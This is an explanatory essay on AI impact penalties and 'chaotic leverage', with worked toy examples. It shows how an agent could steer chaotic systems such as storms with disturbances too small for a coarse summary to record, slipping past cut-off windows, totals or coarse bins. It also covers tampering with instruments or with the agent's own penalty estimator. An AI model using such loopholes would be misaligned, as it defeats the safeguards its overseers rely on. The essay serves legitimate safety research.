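# Chaotic leverage as a loophole in coarse-grained impact measures

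## Impact penalties, coarse summaries and chaos

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI agent changes the world. A designer can subtract this score from the agent's objective as an impact penalty, so that the agent still gains by doing its task but loses in proportion to whatever else it disturbs. Researchers have proposed such penalties since the 2010s as a safeguard for agents whose goals nobody has fully specified. Many of the proposals measure changes in a coarse summary of the world, a chosen list of large-scale variables. Chaotic systems such as the weather are a problem for these summaries because a disturbance too small for the summary to record can grow into a large event, and some critics suspect that a capable agent could cause this on purpose.

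### Why penalise impact instead of listing harms

A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage the walls. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every disruption. An objective that covers one part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent will accept major damage elsewhere for a tiny advantage at its task. Amodei and colleagues thought a general penalty was worth trying because side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for almost any job). Side effects also tend to be bad, since the present state of the world already reflects what people prefer.

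Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, reached a similar idea because they were worried about far more capable systems. A weak system told to filter spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could satisfy the same instruction by shutting down the internet. One told to cure a person's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. Designers could add prohibitions, but they would need more of them each time the system became more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general definition of "low impact" under which even a badly chosen goal would lead to a few more paperclips or filtered messages and nothing disruptive.

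*Low impact*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, also argues that "have few side effects" might be much simpler to learn than which variables matter and which changes to them are bad, since those depend on human values in all their detail. The idea might have a simple core that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training. A list of forbidden changes also becomes incomplete once the agent can affect things its writers never considered. The simple core is still a hope, as the entry gives no compact statement of it. Human values may also be needed to distinguish a harmless consequence of painting cars pink (people notice) from a disastrous one (the paint contains nanomachines that go on replicating). *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) more modestly treats the penalty as a rough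 stand-in for the part of a reward function that specifies what should stay as it is.

### The objective and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is the total the agent maximises, and u is its active goal, such as making paperclips. R is the penalty, which grows with the agent's impact, and μ is a number that sets how heavily impact weighs against the goal.

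Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper bound that the agent can approach without much difficulty. Suppose u gives one point per paperclip up to a thousand and nothing beyond that. An agent with 990 paperclips would incur a large penalty by taking over the steel industry and gain at most ten points. Without the cap, enough extra paperclips could outweigh any penalty. They put no such bound on R.

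A cautious designer might choose μ by starting with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent starts to work. Armstrong and Levinstein did not consider this especially safe, because the designer could take a million small steps in the range where nothing happens and then, with the next one, jump over the useful range into the dangerous one. More recent work has tried to avoid a fixed value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents an online procedure that adjusts the scale as the agent runs and gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

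R also needs a baseline, which is a reference world to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never successfully turns on, and they give that world a physical basis. The signal that starts the agent travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The agent can then compare the probability distributions over future worlds given X and given ¬X.

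The gas gives the event "the agent never ran" a probability above zero, so one can ask what the world would probably look like given that event. The answer does not depend on how likely the event is, so the builders can make X almost certain and still use their machine. They would also seal the agent in a box so that people could not see whether it was running. Otherwise news of an active AI would make the two worlds differ, whatever the agent did. The setup is still somewhat awkward, since engineers who found that the signal had failed would probably send it again.

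Other baselines create different problems, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested in small grid-based simulations. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the penalty also counts changes that other people cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. A baseline in which the agent does nothing removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with skipping that one action, although the designer must then simulate both futures to catch delayed effects.

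Doing nothing can also be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would cause a crash. The no-agent world is still used as a reference point, however. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts an AI's performance as detrimental when it falls below the value of the no-agent world.

### Why a penalty on every physical detail fails

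The obvious penalty counts everything that differs from the baseline. If it counts affected particles, every action gets the same maximum score, because every action affects every particle in its future light cone, the region of space and time that any influence from it can reach. Particles end up in different places depending on whether the agent was switched on, and the difference compounds with time. In Arbital's example, the gravitational ripples from a twitching thumb will eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy.

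Write that score as R_max. The agent's objective for any action a becomes

U(a) = u(a) − μR_max

and subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged. A plan that makes a thousand paperclips in a rented workshop pays exactly as much as a plan that strips a city for its metal. The agent picks whichever action has the highest u, as it would with no penalty at all.

If the baseline is the agent's own inaction, however, doing nothing scores zero and every other action scores close to the maximum. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or, once the designer has lowered the penalty's scale enough for it to act, to act with too little restraint. They add that the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions.

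An agent in training may have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the impact penalty will seem to work. Later the agent may learn enough physics to model each action as affecting everything, and the penalty will then no longer distinguish between actions. According to Arbital, the agent would be safe in training but unsafe in use, possibly after it had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

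Using probabilities does not help at this level of detail either. A description of a world down to the last atom either includes a running agent or does not, so its probability is zero given ¬X or zero given X. The two distributions therefore have no world in common.

### Twenty billion questions

People who ask for a small impact usually mean no important impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, it matters a great deal if the AI eliminates all humans, but little if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. They propose coarse graining as a remedy, under the heading "twenty billion questions".

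The designer picks a very long list of large-scale variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For any world w, the values of these variables form a vector V_w. Continuous quantities such as pressure are binned so that nearly equal readings count as the same. Two worlds v and w are equivalent when V_v = V_w, and a set of equivalent worlds is a cell. The motion of a particular parcel of air over Dhaka is a fine-grained variable that V_w leaves out, so it can differ between two worlds in the same cell.

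The penalty compares the probability of each cell with the agent on and with the agent off, and takes the largest gap:

R = max over cells of |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

A toy version needs only two variables with two values each. The numbers below are invented.

| Cell | Agent off | Agent on, modest plan | Agent on, seizes the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka pressure high, Shanghai up | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
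| Dhaka pressure high, Shanghai down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dhaka pressure low, Shanghai up | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Dhaka pressure low, Shanghai down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| R | | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The modest plan barely changes any probability, so its penalty is small. The takeover makes a fall in the Shanghai market certain, and its penalty is thirty times as large. Since R in this form can never exceed 1, a severe penalty requires a large μ, although the authors wanted a penalty with no upper limit. They also allow for softer versions of the formula, and the largest single gap is a crude statistic when there are very many cells.

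Armstrong and Levinstein want millions of variables, if not billions, as varied as possible, so that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Three hundred yes-or-no variables produce 2^300 cells, or about 10^90. Each extra variable adds a constraint that a dangerous plan must satisfy along with all the others, and Armstrong and Levinstein expected the difficulty of finding such a plan to rise fairly quickly.

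Variables that depend too directly on whether the agent is running, such as its own electricity consumption, have to stay off the list. The whole county's consumption can be included if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from the noise. Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the agent estimates R itself. The designer does not have to define them perfectly either. "Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists and the wire carries only static. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set every variable to any value it liked. They meant the summary to catch the agent before it started making sweeping changes.

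Much of the later work instead measures what the agent is still able to do. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered the impact of language-model agents at evaluation time, for example by emulating an agent's tools so that risky actions show up without consequences. The coarse summary still has one advantage over penalties on the agent's abilities. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) observes that the summary depends only on the state of the world, so an agent cannot escape the penalty by building a second agent to do the work.

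### Chaotic systems and the butterfly effect

A coarse summary leaves out the positions of individual air molecules but includes the air pressure in Dhaka, which ultimately depends on where those molecules go. Lindner and colleagues use weather to illustrate this general difficulty with coarse features: leaving detail out of the description doesn't make the world less sensitive to small perturbations, whose effects can later appear in the variables that remain.

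Weather is a chaotic system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives chaotic systems three properties. They are deterministic, so the exact present state fixes the future. They are nonlinear, meaning that effects are not simply proportional to causes. And they show sensitive dependence: small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Brilliant's *Chaos Theory* states the growth as

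Δ(t) = e^(λt) Δ(0)

where Δ(0) is the initial separation between two states of the system and Δ(t) is their separation after time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference grows. A system has several of these exponents, one for each direction in which its state can vary, and the largest dominates after a while. If it is positive, neighbouring histories come apart.

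The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into this at MIT in 1961, with a weather model of about a dozen variables. In *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*, Campbell (2025) recounts that Lorenz rounded one variable from 0.506127 to 0.506 for a second run and got a completely different forecast.

His rounding error was 0.000127. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that such an error doubles every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. After 24 days it has doubled twelve times and stands at 0.52, as large as the variable itself. Had Lorenz rounded a thousand times more finely, the error would have needed only ten further doublings, or 20 more days, to reach the same size. (The formula holds only while the difference is small. Growth then levels off, because two weather patterns can be only so different from each other.)

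The butterfly effect is a large later difference caused by a tiny earlier one, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Lorenz first spoke of seagulls. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the butterfly came from the title of a lecture he gave in 1972, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) remarked that if a single flap can help to produce a tornado, so can all the earlier and later flaps of the same wings, and that a flap could equally well prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, only the order in which they occur.

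### Estimating first and subtracting afterwards

If that proposal is right, a butterfly changes which storms happen but leaves the probability of a storm roughly unchanged. The coarse penalty relies on a similar distinction. The agent estimates the probability of a cell given X and given ¬X before taking the difference.

Armstrong explained the reason for this order in 2012, using a hurricane as an example. Suppose the agent suspects that its running will change where a hurricane strikes, but has no idea where the new location will be. If the coast is divided into a hundred stretches, each equally likely to be hit, the estimated probability for any one stretch is 0.01 whether the agent is on or off. The difference is zero, so the agent receives no penalty for moving the storm.

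Suppose the agent instead compares before averaging. It imagines one complete future with itself on and one with itself off, measures the difference, and averages the result over many such pairs. If the two landfalls are independent, the storm hits different stretches in 99 pairs out of 100. The agent therefore knows that the average difference is huge without knowing anything about where the storm will go. The same holds for practically every action it could take, so the penalty hits its ceiling again, this time because of the weather.

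A small change in notation can make an impact penalty count unpredictable effects again. Naiff and Goel restate the twenty billion questions with one vector of feature values for the actual world and another for the baseline world, and suggest the expected size of the largest gap between them as one possible penalty. This formula takes the difference before averaging, so a storm moved at random would count in full. That seems inconsistent with their view, in the same review, that a measure should count only impact the agent can predict. They note that lifting a finger may disturb the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, and nobody has such effects in mind when asking an agent to avoid side effects.

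Armstrong and Levinstein defend the same view with an election example. An AI makes breakfast on polling day for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that vote. The consequence is large, but many other small events could have decided an election that close, and they do not want breakfast to count as high impact. They consider what the agent could have predicted beforehand. They think its limited ability to forecast even helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones, because an outcome too chaotic to predict gets nearly the same probability whether the agent is on or off.

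Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse what an agent knows with what is true. For example, it might let an agent release poison into the environment as long as the agent does not know who will be hurt. This objection is weaker against the coarse summary, because an agent that expects poison to kill somebody also expects a higher death toll. If the summary includes death tolls, the agent's estimates with and without the poison will differ even if it cannot identify the victims. The penalty leaves out only the effects the agent cannot foresee. But it relies on the agent's own estimates, so the penalty for causing a hurricane depends on how well the agent can forecast hurricanes, and an agent that forecasts them well enough might also be able to choose where one goes.

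## What chaotic leverage is and what it is not

Chaotic leverage is the deliberate use of a butterfly effect. An agent chooses a small disturbance because it expects an unstable system to amplify it into a large outcome the agent wants. Armstrong and Levinstein treated chaos as something that erases an agent's influence, which seems right only if the agent cannot predict the chaotic process.

### The argument as a list of premises

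Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and first author of the relative reachability paper, raised the problem in the online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019). She observed that taking a different route to work may change who is born, but people hold themselves responsible only for effects they can easily predict. If designers follow the same rule and leave butterfly effects out of the penalty, the agent might have an incentive to cause them deliberately. In a related exchange, she wrote that AI systems, unlike humans, could cause butterfly effects on purpose, and could channel their impact through these effects if the penalty ignores them. The rule does little harm among humans because people can't choose a route to work in order to bring about the birth of a particular child.

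Her remark is only a couple of sentences long. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The penalty compares the world with its baseline only through a coarse summary. (See "Proposed repairs and what each one costs" for what happens when designers change this.)
2. Some differences that the summary leaves out grow into outcomes that matter to people. (See "What experiments on steering chaotic systems have found".)
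3. The agent can tell which disturbance leads to which outcome, and can make that disturbance precisely enough. (See "Whether an agent could know enough to steer".)
4. The penalty does not register the outcome as the agent's impact. (See "How a penalty can miss an outcome that was steered".)
5. The outcome serves the agent's goal. (See "Four test cases and what they show".)

If all five hold, the agent has a reason to make the disturbance.

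Premises 3 and 4 are hard to satisfy together. An agent that steers a storm must have predicted where the storm would go, and Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty uses the agent's own predictions, so it would normally count the storm. The argument works only if the agent knows something when it plans that the penalty does not count, and most of the disagreement about chaotic leverage is about whether that is likely.

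It also matters why the summary is coarse. Krakovna points out that an agent that cannot see air molecules will treat all arrangements of them as the same state, so a summary can be coarse because the agent's senses are weak, without any list of variables. But such an agent could not aim a disturbance at the level of air molecules either. The argument is more worrying when the agent can see the fine detail but its penalty leaves it out. Designers may have good reasons to build agents like that, since people also care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room (Krakovna's example).

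### A worked example

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1. At each step the system doubles x and drops the whole-number part if there is one, which mathematicians write as

x → 2x mod 1

So 0.3 goes to 0.6, and 0.6 goes to 0.2, which is 1.2 without the 1. A small gap between two paths doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

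Suppose the coarse summary records x in bins of width 0.01, so it distinguishes 0.203 from 0.214 but not from 0.207. An agent changes the starting value by 2^-31, about 5 × 10^-10, or roughly one twenty-millionth of the width of a bin. After n steps the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed paths is 2^(n−31). If the starting value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the two paths fall in different bins is the gap divided by 0.01, until the gap is as wide as a bin.

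| Step | Gap between the paths | Chance that the summary reads them differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000005 | about 1 in 20 million |
| 10 | 0.0000005 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 22 | 0.002 | 20% |
| 24 | 0.008 | 78% |
| 25 | 0.016 | certain |
| 30 | 0.5 | certain |

At step 20 the summary would still most likely give the same reading for both paths, and five steps later it can't. By step 30 they are half the range apart, which is as far as they can get, because the map treats 0 and 1 as the same point. (At step 31 the gap becomes exactly 1, which counts as 0, and the paths meet again. This is a quirk of choosing an exact power of two.)

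The agent can use this to pick the reading at step 30. If the undisturbed path would end at 0.203 and the agent wants 0.703, it adds 2^-31 at the start. If it wants 0.453 instead, it adds half as much. In general, it divides the shift it wants by 2^30. It can reach any of the hundred bins by adding or subtracting no more than 2^-31.

This depends on knowing precisely where the path starts. An error in the agent's knowledge also doubles thirty times, so to place the end state within 0.01, the agent must know the start to within 0.01 / 2^30, or about 10^-11. If it only knows the start to within a range of width 10^-9, that range will cover the whole interval by step 30. The agent can still cause a butterfly effect and know that its nudge changes the reading, but it has no chaotic leverage because it can't predict what the reading will be.

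A summary made up of long-run frequencies would miss the steered reading. For almost every starting value, each bin receives 1% of the readings in the long run, even after the nudge, so the histogram stays flat. Lorenz proposed something similar for the frequency of tornadoes. A summary of dated readings, such as the pressure in Dhaka on a given day, would include the steered reading, and the penalty would then depend on the agent's predictions for that day with and without the nudge.

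### Accidental butterfly effects

Every AI system causes butterfly effects, even one that can't forecast anything. In the 2019 discussion, AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan worried that the heat from any computer doing important work will change the weather, and therefore whom people meet and which children they have. The computer causes these enormous consequences without selecting them.

Filan returned to the problem when he interviewed Krakovna for his podcast, AXRP (2021). He said that a butterfly that changes all the weather on Earth a year later probably shouldn't count as having a side effect, but deliberately making a hurricane hit an important city should. He asked what separates the two cases, apart from people caring more about one of them. Krakovna answered that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of what humans value. She may be right, but the two cases also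 differ in their probabilities, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophical essay on the butterfly effect, explains how a tornado can depend on a butterfly in one sense and be independent of it in another. If the butterfly had kept still and everything else had been exactly the same, the tornado might well not have happened. But the probability of a tornado is about the same either way:

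P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

Here k is the exact state of the rest of the weather system. The word "flap" covers many slightly different wing movements. Some lead to a tornado and some don't, and the two kinds are finely mixed, which Park compares to sprinkles in a cookie. The same proportion of the ways of not flapping also lead to a tornado. According to Park, changing almost any event in the distant past amounts to rolling the dice again for the present.

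In the doubling map, an agent might nudge the state by any amount between 0 and 10^-7. After thirty steps, this range has stretched to a length of about 107, so it wraps around the interval about 107 times and spreads almost evenly over the bins. If the agent picks a nudge at random from the range, every bin still has a probability of about 1%. If it picks only from the slivers of the range that lead to the bin from 0.70 to 0.71, each about 10^-11 wide, the probability of that bin rises to nearly 100%.

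In Park's result, the probabilities match unless the distribution over flaps is "pathologically tailored towards a certain outcome". An agent using chaotic leverage does this tailoring, which a real butterfly has no way to do. So Filan's two cases differ in whether somebody has made one outcome more probable, even if the hurricanes are equally large.

### A penalty that is already at its maximum

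Arbital describes a failure called "permissiveness inside chaotic systems" that also ends with a hurricane the agent wanted. In this case, the penalty tracks the world in such fine detail that any action already raises it to its maximum. The agent can then cause a hurricane where it chooses, or destroy a target with lightning, without increasing the penalty, because the air molecules were all going to move anyway.

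If the penalty on the doubling map is the distance between the nudged and undisturbed paths at step 30, a random nudge from the range above incurs an average penalty of about 0.25. An agent that steers towards a fixed bin incurs the same average penalty, provided the undisturbed path is equally likely to end anywhere.

With chaotic leverage, the penalty is close to zero for both the random nudge and the steered one. When a penalty is stuck at its maximum, steering also adds nothing to it, so the two failures can look alike from outside. The stuck penalty does more damage because it no longer deters any action. Chaotic leverage exempts only effects that go through the unstable system, so an agent that strips a city for its metal is still penalized.

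The repairs also pull in opposite directions. A coarse summary answers Arbital's problem by ignoring small differences in the air, and those are the differences a steering agent would use. (An agent that builds a weather-control system to suppress the chaos, which Arbital also imagines, would be a separate failure.)

### Tampering with the instruments

An agent might also keep its penalty low by falsifying the readings. If the summary includes the air pressure in Dhaka, the agent could change the pressure and then adjust the barometer to show the old value. It could also leave the barometer alone and interfere with the penalty calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the agent might modify the part of itself that produces the probability estimates behind R. If the designers have defined those estimates as the output of a particular box, the agent can physically alter the box. A careless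 definition might even let it change the penalty by changing how it preprocesses its inputs. They consider the reply that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they do not find this fully reassuring.

Naiff and Goel set the problem aside by assuming that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world. They compare such tampering to the more general problem of agents interfering with the process that computes their reward.

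Chaotic leverage remains possible under their assumption. The barometer is accurate and the probability estimates are the ones the designers intended, but the disturbance was too small for anything on the list to record when the agent made it. An inspector could expose a doctored barometer by putting a second one next to it, but after a steered storm both would give the same correct reading. Securing the instruments is worthwhile for other reasons, but it doesn't address this problem.

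### Small acts with ordinary effects

A persuasive message is also a physically small act that can have large consequences, but a coarse model can usually predict its effects. If an advertisement persuades a tenth of its readers to buy a car, it will probably do about as well next week, and a forecaster can estimate the sales without knowing anything about the air in the room or the exact state of each reader's brain.

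*More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes a similar distinction. The butterfly effect says that a trivial act can have a large, unpredictable effect somewhere else. Some published psychology research claims that trivial acts have large, consistent and predictable effects. The post argues that these ideas are very different despite their resemblance, and that many effects of the second kind probably can't coexist because they would interfere with each other, like piranhas in one tank.

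Chaotic leverage fits neither description exactly, because its effect is predictable to an agent that knows the present state well enough but isn't consistent. Adding 2^-31 moves the end of one path from 0.203 to 0.703 and the end of another from 0.703 to 0.203. Repeated trials wouldn't show that this nudge "raises x", because its average effect on x is zero. The agent has to work out a new disturbance for each occasion.

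The post also quotes the writer John Cook, who thinks people wrongly conclude from complex systems that there are points of high leverage, and then want to insert a butterfly at just the right time and place. Cook would first ask how far anyone can steer such systems at all, which is a reasonable doubt about premise 3. His other claim, that a flap usually has no effect even in a chaotic system, is harder to accept. A reader of the post replied that ten years after the flap, the storms would be in quite different places, though about as frequent as before. The doubling map supports this reply, since a nudge of 2^-31 changes the reading at step 25 from any starting point. It doesn't settle whether an agent could steer the system, which depends on how much the agent knows.

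Persuasion can also escape an impact penalty, but through a channel the designers left open on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a low-impact agent to be able to give useful advice, so one of their designs exempts the content of its message from the penalty. They warn that the message could still be very dangerous. However, the designers know which channel is exempt and can have people watch it. Chaotic leverage uses a channel that nobody decided to exempt, which might be a slight change in the timing of a cooling fan.

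### Why a modest goal still gives a motive

Even an agent with a small task may have a use for hurricanes. The cap on u only limits how large an impact penalty the agent will accept, so it doesn't help when the impact carries no penalty.

The agent described earlier earns one point per paperclip, up to a thousand. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a storm has a 1% chance of cutting the power and ruining the whole batch, so the agent expects 990 points. It could remove the risk by taking over the electricity grid or by steering the storm away from the power line. μ is 1,000, and R counts only what each plan adds to the ordinary work of making paperclips.

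| Plan | Expected u | R | u − 1,000R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Take over the grid | 1,000 | 0.05 | 950 |
| Steer the storm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The penalty works as intended on the takeover, which gains ten points but incurs a 50-point penalty. Steering the storm gains the same ten points with no penalty, and its advantage would remain even if the gain were a hundredth of a point. Making the penalty heavier doesn't help. With μ at a million, the takeover scores far worse, but the storm plan still scores 1,000 because its penalty is μ times zero.

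Even with a cap on u, the agent can usually gain more by trying to become more certain of success. In the Sorcerer's Apprentice fable, enchanted broomsticks keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full, and Arbital suggests that they may be trying to be as sure as possible that it is full. Similarly, an agent that is 99% sure of its thousand paperclips can still work to raise that to 99.9%, and then higher.

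The penalty can even lead the agent to use the weather. Without it, the agent above would probably take over the grid, which requires no exact knowledge of the atmosphere. Arbital calls the general pattern "nearest unblocked neighbor". When designers penalise the best plan, the next best may be a similar plan that their definition of impact fails to cover. The more an accurate penalty would restrict the agent, the more the agent gains by finding such a gap. Small gains may also accumulate. In *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, Filan (2019) discusses the breakfast that decides an election and worries that an agent free to decide many close outcomes could put a great deal of selection pressure on important features of the world.

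The zero in the table favours the argument, however, because it leaves out the agent's preparations. To steer the storm, the agent has to measure the atmosphere, compute the right disturbance and then make it. A network of new weather stations or a large new computing centre might well show up in the summary. With μ at 1,000, the agent will go ahead only if these preparations add less than 0.01 to R, and with μ at a million they must add less than 0.00001. A heavier penalty could therefore deter the agent from preparing, even though the penalty doesn't register the storm. An agent that already receives detailed weather data for its ordinary work would incur a much smaller penalty.

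## How a penalty can miss an outcome that was steered

Armstrong and Levinstein have a good answer to the worry that an agent could steer a storm without penalty. If the agent can't foresee what a chaotic process will do, its estimates of P(cell | X) and P(cell | ¬X) stay close together. But an agent that steers the process has to foresee the result, which makes the two estimates differ. The penalty should therefore stay small for accidents and grow for deliberate acts, without anyone telling the agent which acts are deliberate.

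The doubling map shows how this works. Suppose the agent wants x to land in the bin from 0.70 to 0.71 at step 30, and expects the undisturbed path to end somewhere else. It knows the starting value only to within some range, and by step 30 that range has stretched by a factor of 2^30. (The table assumes that the stretched range lines up with the edges of the bins.)

| Range at the start | Range at step 30 | Chance of the wanted bin after the best nudge | R |
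|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 × 10^-10 | 1, the whole interval | 1% | 0 |
| 4.7 × 10^-10 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 9.3 × 10^-11 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 9.3 × 10^-12 | 0.01 | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, every bin has a 1% chance whatever the agent does, so there is no penalty. In the other rows, R rises exactly as fast as the agent's power to get the bin it wants.

A designer can turn this into a guarantee by using the total variation distance as R. This is a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two probability distributions are. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), a paper on statistical tests, defines it as the largest gap in probability over any set S of outcomes:

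TV(P, Q) = max over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

It also equals half the sum of the gaps for the single outcomes. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1,000 and the storm affects u only through variables on the list. Steering the storm can then raise expected u by at most 1,000 × TV, so with μ above 1,000 the agent always loses more than it gains. In the earlier example, the agent steered a storm away from a power line to remove a 1% risk to its thousand paperclips. If the summary records whether the line fails, R is 0.01 instead of zero. At μ = 1,000 the penalty is ten points, which cancels the ten points the agent gains, and any heavier weight makes the plan a bad one. (The same arithmetic would also forbid honest work if the list included the agent's paperclips, so the designer has to leave them off.)

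So an agent that foresees a steered outcome incurs a penalty for it, as long as the summary covers the outcome and the agent uses the same predictor for planning and for the penalty. This defence seems right, and it answers the simplest version of the worry. But a real penalty could fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

### A cut-off date before the disturbance has grown

Any penalty that the agent actually computes can cover only a limited period. Naiff and Goel point out that the designer has to choose a window long enough to catch delayed effects. They also see some merit in a limited window, because an agent should undo some of its short-term effects. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. But the penalty leaves out whatever happens after the window ends.

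Chaotic leverage always involves a delay, since the disturbance starts out too small to record and needs time to grow. Suppose the penalty on the doubling map covers every reading up to step 15, while the agent cares about step 30. The agent knows the starting value exactly and adds 2^-31 to it, which moves x at step 30 from 0.203 to 0.703. This nudge has about a 0.3% chance of changing any reading up to step 15. Otherwise R is exactly zero, even though the predictor is perfect and the summary records x at every step it covers.

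The delay can last weeks. Suppose a disturbance in the weather starts at a millionth of the smallest difference the summary can record and doubles every two days, as in the earlier arithmetic. It needs twenty doublings, or 40 days, to show up. After 30 days it has reached only 3% of the smallest recordable difference, so a penalty with a 30-day window would be zero on the day the agent acts.

Whether the penalty counts the storm later, when the window has moved forward, depends on the baseline. On day 35 the storm lies inside the window, but if the baseline is "the agent does nothing from day 35", the storm arrives in that world too, so it never counts as the agent's doing. With Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the agent never ran, the storm counts once the window reaches it, and an agent that adds up its future penalties would take this into account on the first day.

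A penalty can also miss a steered outcome if it compares the two worlds too late. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's other measures compares them in a single slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. An agent that knows the start of the doubling map to about 10^-11 can place x in a bin at step 30, but by step 40 its forecast has spread over the whole interval, with or without the nudge. A penalty that covered only step 40 would be close to zero for an agent that had steered step 30 perfectly. This is probably less of a danger outside the toy system, because a storm that hits a town leaves traces, such as rebuilt houses, that last longer than its effect on the forecast of later weather.

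### Totals that steering leaves unchanged

Suppose a storm is coming and will take one of ten tracks, each with probability 0.1 if the agent is off. The agent can make it take track 3. If the summary counts storms, the count is one whether the agent is on or off, so R is zero and the agent can choose the track without penalty. If the summary records the track instead, the probability of track 3 rises from 0.1 to 1, and the total variation distance is 0.9.

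Designers could have good reasons to record totals. A yearly count of storms is less noisy than a list of dates and places. If Lorenz was right that tiny disturbances change the order of tornadoes but not how often they occur, a count should also keep accidental butterfly effects out of the penalty, but it leaves out steered ones too. Averages have the same weakness. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the average night-time brightness at the South Pole as one variable, and a single unusual night could easily go unnoticed in that average.

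However, a storm affects much more than the number of storms. If track 3 crosses a port, the storm may change shipping volumes, insurance claims and the death toll, and a long list of totals would probably include some of these. The penalty misses the steering only if every recorded total comes out nearly the same. That is hard to arrange for a storm that destroys a city, but much easier for a dry afternoon over one power line, which might not noticeably change any national figure. A penalty on totals therefore seems more likely to miss small gains for the agent than disasters, although many small gains could still add up.

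Another proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein has the same problem. It ignores what happens in each world and compares only the general shape of the two distributions, such as their variance or the number and height of their peaks, on the theory that a powerful agent would make the future unusually predictable. Suppose the agent can already tell that the storm will follow track 7 and moves it to track 3. Both distributions then have a single peak of height 1, so their shapes match. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an agent might produce a distribution that is formally similar to the baseline but in practice concentrated on worlds that serve its goal.

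### What a summary can lose and never regain

An early cut-off date and a list of totals both throw away differences between worlds. The ten tracks show this for several possible summaries.

| What the summary records | Most telling set of outcomes | Probability, agent off | Probability, agent on | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of storms | none | | | 0 |
| Whether the storm takes one of tracks 1 to 5 | tracks 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
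| The exact track | track 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Every physical detail | worlds with a running agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance can only stay the same or fall as the summary gets coarser. This is an instance of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let f be any rule that assigns each world to a cell, and let f(P) be the distribution over cells that results from a distribution P over worlds. Then

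TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

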